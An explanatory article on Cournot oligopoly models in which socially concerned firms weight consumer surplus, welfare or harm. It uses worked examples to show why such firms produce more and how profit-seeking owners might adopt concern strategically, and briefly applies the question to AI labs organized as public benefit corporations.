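# Socially Concerned Firms in Oligopoly and Why They Can Compete Harder

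## Competition among a few firms, and firms that want more than profit

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the price and the other sellers. The standard theory assumes that every seller maximizes profit. One branch of economics studies oligopolies in which some or all firms are socially concerned, meaning that they give weight to their customers' gains, the welfare of society or the damage that production does. In many of these models, a socially concerned firm sells more than an ordinary firm would and leaves its rivals with less, although one might expect it to compete gently. The result depends on what exactly the firm cares about and on how the firms compete. It has some practical interest now that companies developing artificial intelligence have written public purposes into their charters.

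### A market with two sellers

Most of this literature builds on a model that bears the name of Antoine Cournot, who published the first version in 1838. Two firms sell an identical good. Each decides how much to produce without knowing the other's decision, and the market then sets the price. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, works through the modern form of it, and the simplest case needs only a line of algebra. Let the firms sell quantities q₁ and q₂, with total Q = q₁ + q₂, and let the price be

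p = 1 − Q.

Economists call this the inverse demand function: it gives the price at which buyers will take exactly the quantity on sale. The units are arbitrary. Here 1 is both the highest price anyone would pay and the quantity buyers would take if the good were free. Production costs nothing. (A constant cost per unit would change the scale and little else. Osborne's own example has demand p = 120 − Q and a cost of 30 per unit, and each firm ends up selling 30, a third of the 90 units that buyers would take at cost.)

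Firm 1's profit is price times quantity, (1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁. Hold q₂ fixed, differentiate with respect to q₁ and set the result to zero:

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, so q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2.

This is firm 1's best response, the output that best serves its objective for each output its rival might choose. If the rival sells nothing, firm 1 is a monopolist and sells 1/2. If the rival sells 1/4, firm 1 sells 3/8. Firm 2 has the same rule with the subscripts swapped.

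In equilibrium, each firm's output is its best response to the other's, so neither firm would want to change its output alone. With identical firms, q = (1 − q)/2, so each produces 1/3. Total output is 2/3, the price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If firm 1 starts at the monopoly output of 1/2 and the firms take turns choosing their best responses, firm 2 produces 1/4, firm 1 moves to 3/8, firm 2 moves to 5/16, and both outputs converge to 1/3.

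Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay for the good minus what they do pay. With this demand line, it is the area of a triangle, Q²/2, or 2/9 in the duopoly. In a market that harms no outsiders, total welfare is consumer surplus plus the profits of all the firms. The table compares the duopoly with a monopoly and with a market in which competition has pushed the price down to cost.

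| | Total output | Price | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Cournot duopoly | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Price equal to cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Buyers are 5/18 worse off in the duopoly than in the last row. The firms gain 4/18 as profit. Nobody gains the remaining 1/18, which is the value of units that people wanted but the firms did not make.

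### Why each firm holds output back

At the duopoly price, some people would still pay slightly less than 1/3 for a good that costs nothing to produce. Neither firm sells to them, because everyone pays the same price and selling more would lower it. If firm 1 puts an extra 0.01 units on the market, it sells them at about 1/3 each and takes in roughly 0.0033. But the price also falls by 0.01 on the 1/3 of a unit it was already selling, which loses it roughly 0.0033. The gain and loss cancel, so the firm has no reason to sell more.

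With the same price cut, the rival loses about 0.0033 on its own sales and buyers gain about 0.0067, since all 2/3 of a unit on the market is now cheaper. A profit-maximizing firm counts neither amount. Two such firms together sell more than a monopolist would because each ignores its rival's loss, but less than the quantity that would maximize welfare because each ignores the buyers' gain. Most of what follows about socially concerned firms depends on which of these gains and losses a firm counts.

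Both firms would earn more if they could agree to split the monopoly output, with each selling 1/4 and earning 1/8 instead of 1/9. But the best response to a rival selling 1/4 is to sell 3/8, which earns 9/64, or about 0.14, so each firm has reason to break the agreement. Osborne shows more generally that Cournot equilibrium outputs do not maximize the firms' joint profit.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

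The best response in this market slopes downward. If firm 2 raises its output from 1/3 to 0.4, firm 1's best response falls from 1/3 to 0.3. Firm 1 cuts its output by half of firm 2's increase, so total output still rises, from about 0.67 to 0.7.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer named this pattern in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). Choices are strategic substitutes when more aggressive play by one firm, such as a higher quantity or a lower price, reduces what its rivals gain from being slightly more aggressive, and strategic complements when it increases that gain. In the two-firm market above, firm 1's profit from a little more output is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂ per unit, which falls as q₂ rises, so the quantities are strategic substitutes. Prices are often strategic complements, because a firm usually wants to cut its price when a rival does.

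Bulow and colleagues point out that substitutes and complements can each arise whether firms compete on quantity or on price. Quantities become complements, for example, when demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. The distinction matters here because a concerned firm affects the market both through its own change of behaviour and through its rivals' reply, which can go in either direction.

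### What the firm maximizes

Everything so far rests on the assumption that each firm maximizes its own profit, π. A modeller can replace that objective and leave demand, costs and the order of moves exactly as they were. The replacements in common use are these:

| Objective | Formula | Organizations it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | π | Ordinary shareholder-owned companies |
| Profit plus a share of consumer surplus | π + θ·CS | Firms with social charters, some nonprofits, consumer cooperatives |
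| Profit mixed with total welfare | (1 − α)π + α·W | State-owned and partly privatized firms |
| Profit minus a share of harm | π − δ·H | Firms that count their pollution or other damage |

The objective in the second row is the standard one. Kopel and Brand (2012), in *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, call a firm with this objective "socially concerned" and model its competition with a profit-maximizer. The weight θ is the value the firm places on one unit of buyers' gain relative to one unit of profit. At θ = 1/2, the firm would accept a loss of up to 50 cents to make buyers a dollar better off. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, use the same linear market as their benchmark and note that economists use consumer surplus as a stand-in for many non-profit motives. This is convenient but rather loose,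 because consumer surplus counts a dollar gained by a rich buyer the same as a dollar gained by a poor one, while a charity may care specifically about its poorest customers.

CS in the formula normally covers every buyer in the market, including the rival's. A consumer cooperative, whose owners are its customers, has a more obvious reason to count only their surplus, and some models do this.

The third row, unlike the second, includes the rival's profit, which is part of total welfare, W. When the price falls, a firm with α = 1 therefore counts the rival's loss, while a firm with θ = 1 in the second row does not. In a *mixed oligopoly*, a public body that maximizes welfare competes with profit-seeking firms. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports an odd result from earlier work on such markets: a planner who wants the highest welfare should not adopt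 welfare as its objective. Rivals respond to the objective, so maximizing welfare directly can lead to less of it than pursuing another objective would. *The Effect of Strategic Firm Objectives on Competition* (2015) puts both concerns into one formula, with separate weights on consumer surplus and on competitors' profits. Public firms, socially concerned firms and firms that partly cooperate with each other are special cases of it.

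Models of firms that care about environmental harm subtract it from the firm's objective. In *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues, 2025), one type of firm maximizes profit minus a share δ of the social cost of carbon emissions, a cost that depends on both firms' emissions. In *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2015), the firm counts only its own share of the pollution, together with consumer surplus. *What Corporate Social Responsibility Motivations are better for The Environment?* (Villena, 2020) writes the general case as profit plus a share of consumer surplus minus a share of environmental damage, and obtains the other types of firm by setting one or both weights to zero.

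A firm has a benefit-valuing objective if it counts the good its product does for people, and a harm-internalizing objective if it counts the damage its activity does to others. People commonly call both "responsibility", but they are separate terms with opposite signs in the models, and a firm can have either without the other.

Economists use two definitions of corporate social responsibility, which Fanti and Buccella (2018) describe in *A note on the social responsibility in a bilateral monopoly*. One includes anything a firm does voluntarily beyond what the law requires, and the other includes only what reduces its profit. In the formulas above, a firm with a positive θ is willing to give up profit for its customers' sake, but whether it actually earns less depends on how its rivals respond.

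### Organizations behind the formulas

Real organizations do not publish a θ, but one might infer it from their charters, owners and pay schemes. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm suggest that a firm could acquire its weight by signing a corporate charter or by hiring a manager known for social concern. Their opening example is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In 2012 it set up a unit for the least developed countries and tied the unit's incentives to sales volume instead of profit. Prices there fell sharply, other drug companies followed, and competition became fiercer. GlaxoSmithKline also hoped to gain market share, so its motives were not purely benevolent. Borsenberger and colleagues have in mind mission-driven firms such as La Poste Groupe, the French postal company, which funded part of the research.

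The public benefit corporation is the closest legal equivalent of these objectives. It is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute defines a public benefit as a "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)", which covers both benefit-valuing and harm-internalizing objectives. It does not set weights for the three considerations. A director meets the duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Because θ or δ can be large or close to zero, one can predict little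 about how the company will compete from its legal form alone.

### Buyers who pay extra

Other research on corporate social responsibility keeps profit as the firm's objective but assumes that buyers value responsible conduct. In *Strategic Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility (ECSR) Certification and Endogenous Market Structure* (2023), buyers value a firm's environmental effort. A firm seeks certification only when it is profitable, and then spends the minimum needed to earn it. *Branding through responsibility* (2025) uses data on instant noodles in South Korea and finds that the good works of one maker, Ottogi, made buyers value its noodles more, beyond the effect of its advertising.

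These firms maximize profit, but their customers value responsibility. A reputation for responsibility sets a firm's product apart from rival products, and products that differ compete less directly. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm accept that responsibility of this kind may soften competition. When social concern is instead part of the firm's own objective and the goods are identical, it can affect the market only through the firm's choice of output or price. A firm can have both motives, and outsiders learn little about which it has from its advertising of good works.

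### The question about AI labs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and it kept that form when it filed a draft registration to sell shares to the public (Anthropic 2026). Its 2021 certificate committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison 2026); later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large effects on people outside the market, from threats to humanity to great gains in safety and health (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*), so both the benefit term and the harm term in such a company's objective could be large. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance 2023), the founders also believe that the company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. Would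 valuing what its technology can do for people lead a lab to advance capability faster, and when would its concern lead it to hold back instead?

Economists who model a firm as maximizing π + θ·CS, or profit plus weighted consumer surplus, find that concern for consumers makes it produce more ordinary goods, and some extend this result to research spending. Others argue that even owners who want only profit would choose a concerned manager because of the effect on rivals. A firm that considers the harm from its product has a reason to produce less, though its rivals may replace some of that output. In the debate about AI, some people cite the technology's benefits as grounds for building it quickly, while others attribute the race to each lab's wish to get there before a less careful rival. It is also uncertain how widely these arguments apply. Profit-seeking rivals may drive concerned firms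 out, results that hold when firms compete on quantity may not hold when they compete on price, and labs that share a concern may find it easier to slow down together.

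## Why a firm that values its customers' gains produces more

A profit-maximizing duopolist stops at an output of 1/3 because it ignores what buyers would gain if it sold more. A socially concerned firm counts part of that gain, so it has a reason to produce more. On this view, a sincere wish to benefit consumers makes a firm a tougher competitor, because the most direct way to benefit them is to sell more at a lower price. Its rival is left with less demand and produces less, so the concerned firm can earn more than it would have by maximizing profit.

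### The extra term

Suppose firm 1 puts a weight θ on consumer surplus, Q²/2, and firm 2 maximizes profit. Firm 1's objective is then

V = (1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + θ·Q²/2.

Hold q₂ fixed, differentiate with respect to q₁ and set the result to zero:

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ + θQ = 0.

Without θQ, this is the profit maximizer's condition. When firm 1 sells a little more, the price falls on all Q units, including the rival's, so buyers save Q times the price cut. The firm counts a share θ of that saving, which gives the extra term. At the ordinary duopoly outputs, buyers gain 0.0067 from an extra 0.01 units. A firm with θ = 0.2 values that gain at about 0.0013, so it sells the extra units.

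Solving for q₁ gives the concerned firm's best response, which Planer-Friedrich and Sahm derive for any number of firms:

q₁ = (1 − (1 − θ)q₂)/(2 − θ).

A profit maximizer produces (1 − q₂)/2, where q₂ is its rival's output. If the rival sells nothing, the profit maximizer sells 1/2 and the concerned firm sells 1/(2 − θ), or 0.556 at θ = 0.2. The concerned firm also responds less to its rival's output, with a slope of −(1 − θ)/(2 − θ) instead of −1/2. If the rival adds 0.1 units, a profit maximizer cuts its output by 0.05, while a firm with θ = 0.2 cuts its output by 0.044.

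The concerned firm cuts back less in response to its rival's expansion because that expansion has two effects. The price falls, so an extra unit earns less, which is the ordinary reason to cut back. But more units are now on the market, so any further price cut saves buyers more, and the concerned firm puts some value on that saving. At θ = 1 the two effects cancel and the slope is zero. The firm then sells 1 whatever its rival does, which is the quantity that would bring the price down to cost if the rival sold nothing.

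### A concerned firm against a profit maximizer

If θ = 0.2 and both firms start at an output of 1/3, firm 1 prefers to produce 0.407. Firm 2's best response is 0.296, firm 1 then raises its output to 0.424, and the outputs settle at 0.429 and 0.286. Andaluz and Jarne's *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool* gives the equilibrium outputs for any θ, which in this market are (1 + θ)/(3 − θ) for the concerned firm and (1 − θ)/(3 − θ) for the profit maximizer.

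| | Both maximize profit | Firm 1 has θ = 0.2 | Both have θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.385 |
| Firm 2's output | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.385 |
| Price | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.231 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.089 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.089 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.222 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| Total welfare | 0.444 | 0.459 | 0.473 |

In the middle column, firm 1's output is up by 0.095 and firm 2's is down by half as much. Buyers gain 0.033 and firm 1 gains 0.011. Firm 2 loses 0.029, although firm 1 places no value on harming it.

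### Why caring less about profit can bring in more

A firm that puts some weight on something other than profit earns less as long as its rival's output stays the same. If firm 2 stayed at 1/3 while firm 1 sold 0.429, firm 1 would earn 0.102, less than the 0.111 it started with. A concerned monopolist, which has no rival to respond, also earns less, 0.247 instead of 0.25 at θ = 0.2.

In the duopoly, however, firm 2 cuts its output to 0.286. This raises the price of everything firm 1 sells and adds 0.020 to its profit, more than twice the 0.009 it lost by overproducing. When θ is small, the gain must exceed the loss, because a firm near its profit-maximizing output loses almost nothing by selling slightly more, while its gain from the rival's cut is proportional to the size of that cut.

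An ordinary firm cannot do the same by announcing that it will sell 0.429, because firm 2 has no reason to believe it. If firm 2 did believe the announcement and cut back to 0.286, the ordinary firm would prefer to sell 0.357 and earn 0.128. The concerned firm wants to sell 0.429 when its rival sells 0.286. It gives up the extra profit from selling 0.357 because, by its own weighting, buyers would lose more from the cutback than it would gain. Firm 2 can therefore believe that a sincerely concerned firm will sell 0.429, which is probably the best argument for the position.

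Concern raises profit only up to a point. Firm 1's profit peaks at θ = 1/3, falls back to 1/9 at θ = 0.6, and reaches zero at θ = 1, when it supplies the whole market at cost. Owners who want only profit might therefore choose some concern. A sincerely concerned firm might well go past the peak, since it values the further gains to buyers.

The advantage also depends on having a rival that cuts its output in response. When both firms have θ = 0.2, as in the last column of the table, each earns 0.089, less than if neither cared. Hamada (2022), in *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms*, likewise finds lower profits and higher welfare when two concerned firms compete than when two profit maximizers do. A single concerned firm gains more when it faces more profit-maximizing rivals, because more of them cut output. The general formula of Planer-Friedrich and Sahm implies that one firm with θ = 0.2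 among five earns 0.043, compared with 0.028 if all five maximize profit.

### Whose gains the firm counts

So far the concerned firm has counted the surplus of every buyer in the market. *Why Firms Should Care for all Consumers* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2015) compares this with a firm that counts only its own customers' surplus, written as q₁²/2. The extra term in the firm's condition is then θq₁ instead of θQ, because the firm does not count the benefit of a price cut to its rival's customers.

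Concern for total welfare has exactly the same effect, which is more surprising, since welfare includes the gains of all buyers. But the rival's loss on its q₂ units offsets part of what buyers save on all Q units, and what remains is a gain on q₁ units. In symbols, the derivative of total welfare with respect to q₁ is 1 − Q, and a firm that maximizes (1 − α)π + αW has the condition

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ + αq₁ = 0.

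Hino and Zennyo (2015), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Strategic Relationships*, obtain the corresponding best response, (1 − q₂)/(2 − α), which is the own-customer rule with α in place of θ. The last two columns of the table below are calculated for a weight of 0.2 and a profit-maximizing rival.

| What firm 1 counts besides its profit | Extra term | Best response | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
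| Nothing | 0 | (1 − q₂)/2 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| All consumers' surplus | θQ | (1 − (1 − θ)q₂)/(2 − θ) | 0.429 | 0.122 |
| Its own customers' surplus | θq₁ | (1 − q₂)/(2 − θ) | 0.385 | 0.118 |
| Total welfare | αq₁ | (1 − q₂)/(2 − α) | 0.385 | 0.118 |

All of these firms sell more than a profit maximizer, but concern for all consumers adds nearly twice as much output as concern for the firm's own customers or for welfare. It also makes the firm cut its output less when a rival expands. If the rival adds 0.1 units, a firm that cares about its own customers cuts its output by 0.056, more than the 0.05 of a profit maximizer. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm also model competition between a firm that cares about all consumers and one that cares about its own customers. With a weight of 0.382 each, the first sells 0.5 and earns 0.095, while the second sells 0.309 and earns 0.059.

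The size of the difference depends somewhat on using q₁²/2 as the surplus of firm 1's customers. This formula fits a market in which the rival serves the buyers willing to pay the most and firm 1 serves those who remain. If each firm's customers were instead a random sample of all buyers, the surplus of firm 1's customers would be q₁Q/2 and the extra term would be θ(q₁ + Q)/2, halfway between the two in the table.

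*The Effect of Strategic Firm Objectives on Competition* uses a general objective that lets a firm care about its rival and its buyers to different degrees. If the firm puts a weight λ on the rival's profit, the extra term becomes θQ − λq₂. Starting from equal outputs, the firm expands if λ is less than 2θ and cuts back if it is more. A firm that cares about everyone in its industry could therefore be a soft competitor, and a socially concerned firm's toughness depends on it giving little weight to its rival's losses.

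*On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* shows that, with linear demand and equal, constant unit costs, a public firm that maximizes welfare supplies the whole market and its profit-seeking rival sells nothing. A firm that gives full weight to all consumers' gains (θ = 1) produces the same outcome. If the rival produced anyway, the welfare maximizer would cut its own output by the same amount, but the firm with θ = 1 would not.

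### When both firms can hire managers

The owner of a profit-maximizing firm can also make it compete aggressively, by paying its manager a bonus on sales revenue as well as on profit. The manager then disregards part of the production cost and sells more than would maximize profit, and the rival cuts its output. If concern for consumers had only the same effect as a sales bonus, a socially concerned firm might lose its advantage once its rival could pay such a bonus.

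Kopel and Brand tested this in their 2012 model, in which a concerned firm faces a profit maximizer and each may hire a manager to choose its output. In equilibrium, both hire one. As long as the firms' unit costs are similar, the concerned firm still has the larger market share and the higher profit. Its profit rises and then falls as θ increases, and Kopel and Brand conclude that it pays to take stakeholders' interests into account, "but not too much".

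A later model, in *Why Do Socially Concerned Firms Provide Low-powered Incentives to Their Managers?* (Kopel and Brand, 2013), includes a case in which both firms pay bonuses to managers who care only about their pay. The concerned firm then produces 2(1 + θ)/(5 − θ) and the other produces 2(1 − θ)/(5 − θ). The bonus works only if production cost is positive, so the units here make the highest price anyone would pay exceed the unit cost by 1. With no concern (θ = 0), each firm sells 0.4 and earns 0.08. At θ = 0.2, the concerned firm sells 0.5 and earns 0.083, its highest profit at any θ, while its rival sells 0.333 and earns 0.056. The concerned firm's profit rises by about 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the market without managers, so the rival's bonus removes much of the gain, but the concerned firm still produces more.

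The result changes if the concerned firm pays a flat salary to a manager who shares its aims and its profit-maximizing rival pays a sales bonus. The concerned firm then sells more than its rival only if θ is above about 0.22. At θ = 0.2, it sells 0.378 and the rival sells 0.4. Kopel and Brand find that a flat salary serves a strongly concerned firm's objective better than a bonus, because the firm's concern already makes the manager compete aggressively.

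Concern can also lower output. Fanti and Buccella (2017), in *Corporate social responsibility, profits and welfare with managerial firms*, study two firms whose managers weigh consumer surplus but whose owners set the managers' output bonuses to maximize profit. Without concern, each firm sells 0.4. If both managers put a weight of 0.2 on consumer surplus, each sells 0.391, and at 0.5 each sells 0.375. Profits rise and buyers are worse off. An owner pays a bonus on output to make the rival produce less, but a concerned rival cuts its output less, so the owner gains less from the bonus. The owners therefore reduce the bonus, which lowers output by more than the managers' concern raises it, and above a weight of about 0.22 they penalize output instead. Concern reliably raises output only if the people who set the manager's pay share it, as in Kopel and Brand's model, where the concerned firm's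 owners choose the bonus with consumers in mind.

### What the result depends on

The examples all use a straight demand line. For a given output of the rival, this hardly matters, since a lower price helps buyers on any demand curve that slopes downward and the extra term is always positive. The curve's shape matters for the rival's reply. In a market with two equally concerned firms, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that a firm which becomes more concerned sells more and its rival sells less whenever

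(1 − θ)p′ + (1 − 2θ)Qp″ < 0,

where p′ is the slope of the demand curve and p″ measures how the slope changes. On a straight line p″ is zero and the condition holds for every θ below 1. With θ at or below 1/2, it can fail only if the curve flattens quickly as output grows. *Dynamic behavior in a Cournot duopoly with social responsibility* uses such a curve, with constant elasticity, and still finds that greater concern lowers the price and raises the concerned firms' market share. Costs matter too: a concerned firm with much higher unit costs than its rival need not come out ahead.

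The concerned firm sells more even if its rival does not expect it to, but it gains a profit advantage only if the rival does. Suppose firm 2 believes firm 1 is an ordinary profit maximizer and produces 1/3. Firm 1 then sells 0.407 and earns 0.106, less than the 0.111 it would earn without concern. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm assume that firms publicly commit to θ. Kopel and Brand argue that a manager's career and past decisions reveal what the manager cares about, which is plausible for a well-known executive but less so for a new company.

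A rival might also learn from experience, since it only needs to know how much the concerned firm sells, not why. Andaluz and Jarne prove that two concerned firms always reach the equilibrium if each keeps moving its output part of the way towards its best response to the other's last output. If the firms know less about the market and raise output whenever a little more would serve their objective, they can overshoot. Above a certain speed of adjustment, outputs cycle and eventually become erratic.

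Finally, the good in these examples harms nobody, so more of it is better until the price falls to cost. A firm that also counts pollution or other damage may want to sell less. In simulations by Borsenberger and colleagues, a welfare-maximizing firm sold 15.14 units when emissions did little damage, while a firm without its concern sold 9.20 against a similar rival. When emissions did ten times as much damage, the welfare maximizer left the market.

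## Social concern as a commitment that profit-seeking owners would choose

A firm that puts some weight on its customers' gains can earn more than a profit maximizer would in its place, provided its rival knows this and cuts output in response. Owners who want only profit could therefore write a social purpose into the company's charter, or hire a manager who believes in one, to earn this extra profit. Social concern serves as a commitment, a visible, hard-to-reverse choice that changes how rivals expect the firm to act. The firm competes just as hard as a sincerely concerned one, but the argument that it will do so depends much more on whether rivals can see the commitment and whether owners can reverse it.

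### Handing decisions to someone with other aims

Economists worked out the logic of this kind of commitment before they applied it to social responsibility. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, begins with Thomas Schelling's remark about employing sadists to guard prisoners. Someone who might not carry out a threat can make it believable by putting a person in charge who would. In Vickers's business example, a monopolist faces a possible entrant. The monopolist would earn more by sharing the market with the entrant than by fighting it, so a threat to fight is empty. If the monopolist has left the decision to managers who prefer to fight, the entrant has reason to stay out, and the monopolist avoids a fight.

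*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applied this idea, known as strategic delegation, to managers' pay. Two owners first choose pay schemes, and their managers then choose outputs. Each manager's pay rises with α times profit plus (1 − α) times sales revenue, so an α below 1 amounts to a sales bonus.

Suppose that the highest price anyone would pay is 1.5 and a unit costs 0.5 to make. The difference is 1, as in the earlier examples, and two profit maximizers again sell 1/3 and earn 1/9 each. If only one owner can pay a sales bonus, the best choice is α = 1/2. The manager then treats the unit cost as 0.25 and sells 1/2, the rival cuts back to 1/4, and the owner earns 1/8. If both owners pay bonuses, each sets α at 0.6, each firm sells 0.4, and profits fall to 2/25, or 0.08. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise found that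 delegation moves firms competing on quantity closer to perfect competition. (Under price competition the effect reverses, so the results below are about firms that compete on quantity.)

### The owners' choice of θ

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm replace sales revenue with consumer surplus. In the first stage of their game, the owners of each firm publicly fix its weight θ, with only profit in mind. In the second, the firms choose outputs to serve the objectives they now have. One solves the game backwards, beginning with the outputs. For two firms with weights θ₁ and θ₂, these give

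p = (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)/(3 − θ₁ − θ₂) and q₁ = (1 + θ₁ − θ₂)/(3 − θ₁ − θ₂).

Multiplying the two gives the profit that firm 1's owners can expect:

π₁ = ((1 − θ₂)² − θ₁²)/(3 − θ₁ − θ₂)².

They choose θ₁ to make this as large as possible, taking θ₂ as given. The solution is

θ₁ = (1 − θ₂)²/(3 − θ₂).

Firm 1's best weight against a profit-maximizing rival (θ₂ = 0) is 1/3. Firm 1 then sells 1/2 and earns 1/8, and its rival sells 1/4 and earns 1/16.

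The outputs and profits are the same as under the sales bonus because the rival reacts only to how much firm 1 will sell. In both cases the owners are in effect picking a point on the rival's best-response line, and the most profitable point is where firm 1 sells 1/2. A Stackelberg leader, meaning a firm that can fix its output before its rival chooses, would also pick 1/2. Hamada finds that a concerned firm facing a profit maximizer ends up in the leader's position, even though the two firms choose their outputs at the same time.

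### When both owners choose concern

The rival's owners can make the same calculation. The best weight falls as the other firm's rises: it is 1/3 against 0, about 0.23 against 0.2, and 0.1 against 0.5. The two choices are consistent when both firms have

θ = (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.219.

The same weight would emerge if the market selected firms by their profits instead of owners choosing it. When both firms have this weight, each sells 0.390 at a price of 0.219 and earns 0.086, less than the 0.111 each would earn if neither had any concern. The table gives one firm's profit when each firm's owners can choose only between no concern and a weight of 0.219.

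| | Rival has θ = 0 | Rival has θ = 0.219 |
|---|---|---|
| Own θ = 0 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Own θ = 0.219 | 0.123 | 0.086 |

Whatever the rival does, each firm's owners earn more with concern than without it. Both therefore choose it and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the full game, the best weight depends on the rival's, but it is never zero against a rival with θ below 1.

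The dilemma raises consumer surplus from 0.222 to 0.305 and lowers the firms' combined profit by 0.051, so total welfare rises by 0.032. GlaxoSmithKline's low-price unit for the least developed countries, which other drug companies copied, roughly fits this pattern, but Planer-Friedrich and Sahm do not report how the companies' profits changed. A reward for sales volume is also closer to Fershtman and Judd's bonus than to a weight on consumer surplus.

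In Andaluz and Jarne's model, each owner can pay the manager for profit alone, for profit and revenue, or for profit and consumer surplus. Both choose consumer surplus, even though an ordinary sales bonus would also work as a commitment. When one firm uses consumer surplus and the other uses revenue, the first earns 0.089 and the second 0.077. A manager who cares about consumers cuts output less when the rival expands, so the rival's owner gains less from being aggressive. For the same reason, profits are slightly higher when both firms use consumer surplus (0.086) than when both use revenue (0.08). Buyers do slightly worse, since each firm sells 0.39 instead of 0.4.

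A weight on total welfare has a very different effect. A firm that cares about welfare cuts its output more than a profit maximizer would when its rival expands, so the rival gains more from expanding. Hino and Zennyo show that each owner then wants a higher weight than the rival's. The best reply to no concern is a weight of 1/2, the best reply to 1/2 is 2/3, the best reply to 2/3 is 3/4, and so on towards 1, where price equals cost and neither firm earns a profit. If one owner must choose first, that owner chooses no concern and earns 1/16, while the other chooses a weight of 1/2 and earns 1/8. With consumer surplus, the owner who chooses first takes the higher weight and earns the higher profit. Owners looking for a profitable commitment would therefore need to choose their social purpose carefully.

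### More firms and unequal costs

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm solve the game for any number of firms. The values below follow from their formula.

| Number of firms | Weight each chooses | Price without concern | Price with concern | Profit per firm without concern | Profit per firm with concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.111 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
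| 4 | 0.178 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.167 | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

Each owner chooses a smaller weight on social concern when there are more rivals, and the weight approaches zero as the number of firms grows without limit. Fershtman and Judd found the same for sales bonuses. But the share of profit lost rises with the number of firms, from about a quarter with two firms to about 70 per cent with five, because the weights add up across the market and every firm's extra output lowers the price for all of them.

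Strategic concern can lower profits while the number of firms is fixed, and firms with fixed costs may then be unable to stay in business. Suppose each firm must pay a fixed cost of 0.036. Four profit maximizers can survive, since each earns 0.040 before that cost. Once owners use concern strategically, even three firms would earn too little to cover it, and only two remain. Each of the two earns about 0.050 after the fixed cost, compared with 0.004 for each of the four, so strategic concern can eventually raise profits for the firms that survive. Total output is 0.781 instead of 0.8, which leaves buyers slightly worse off, but welfare is higher because two firms incur the fixed cost instead of four.

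The evidence fits the model only loosely. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm acknowledge that several empirical studies find more social responsibility in more competitive markets, whereas the weights in the table fall as rivals are added. They suggest that firms in markets with many competitors adopt social responsibility in the hope of reducing that number. This explanation is somewhat strained because the owners in their model take the number of firms as given when they choose θ.

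Costs also affect who commits. If one firm's unit cost is 0.1 higher than the other's, the efficient firm chooses a weight of about 0.29 and the other about 0.15. If the difference is 1/3, the weights are 1/2 and zero, and the costlier firm sells nothing. It would have sold 1/9 if neither firm had any concern. The efficient firm chooses a larger weight because it loses less on each extra unit it produces. This makes the link between responsibility and profit hard to interpret. Hino and Zennyo cite a survey of 109 studies of that link. Of these, 54 found a positive relationship, 7 found a negative one, 28 found no significant relationship and 20 had mixed results. A positive relationship could arise because concern raises profit, or because firms that were already more profitable had more reason to adopt it.

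### Keeping a newcomer out

Social concern can also deter entry, as the combative managers do in Vickers's example. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm consider a monopolist that fixes its θ before a possible entrant decides whether to pay an entry cost, e, and chooses its own θ. If e is above 1/8, the entrant stays out anyway, so the monopolist chooses no concern. If e is below about 0.0034, keeping the entrant out would cost too much, so the monopolist lets it in. The monopolist then chooses a θ of 0.479 and the entrant 0.108, and they earn 0.097 and 0.045 respectively before the entry cost.

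Between those two values, the monopolist does best by adopting just enough concern to make entry unprofitable:

θ = 1 − 2e − 2√(e(1 + e)).

For an entry cost of 0.05, the required weight is 0.44. The monopolist then sells 0.642 and earns 0.230, which is less than the 0.25 it would earn with no threat of entry but more than twice what it would earn by letting the entrant in. A lower entry cost requires more concern. At an entry cost of 0.02, the weight is 0.67 and the monopolist sells 0.754.

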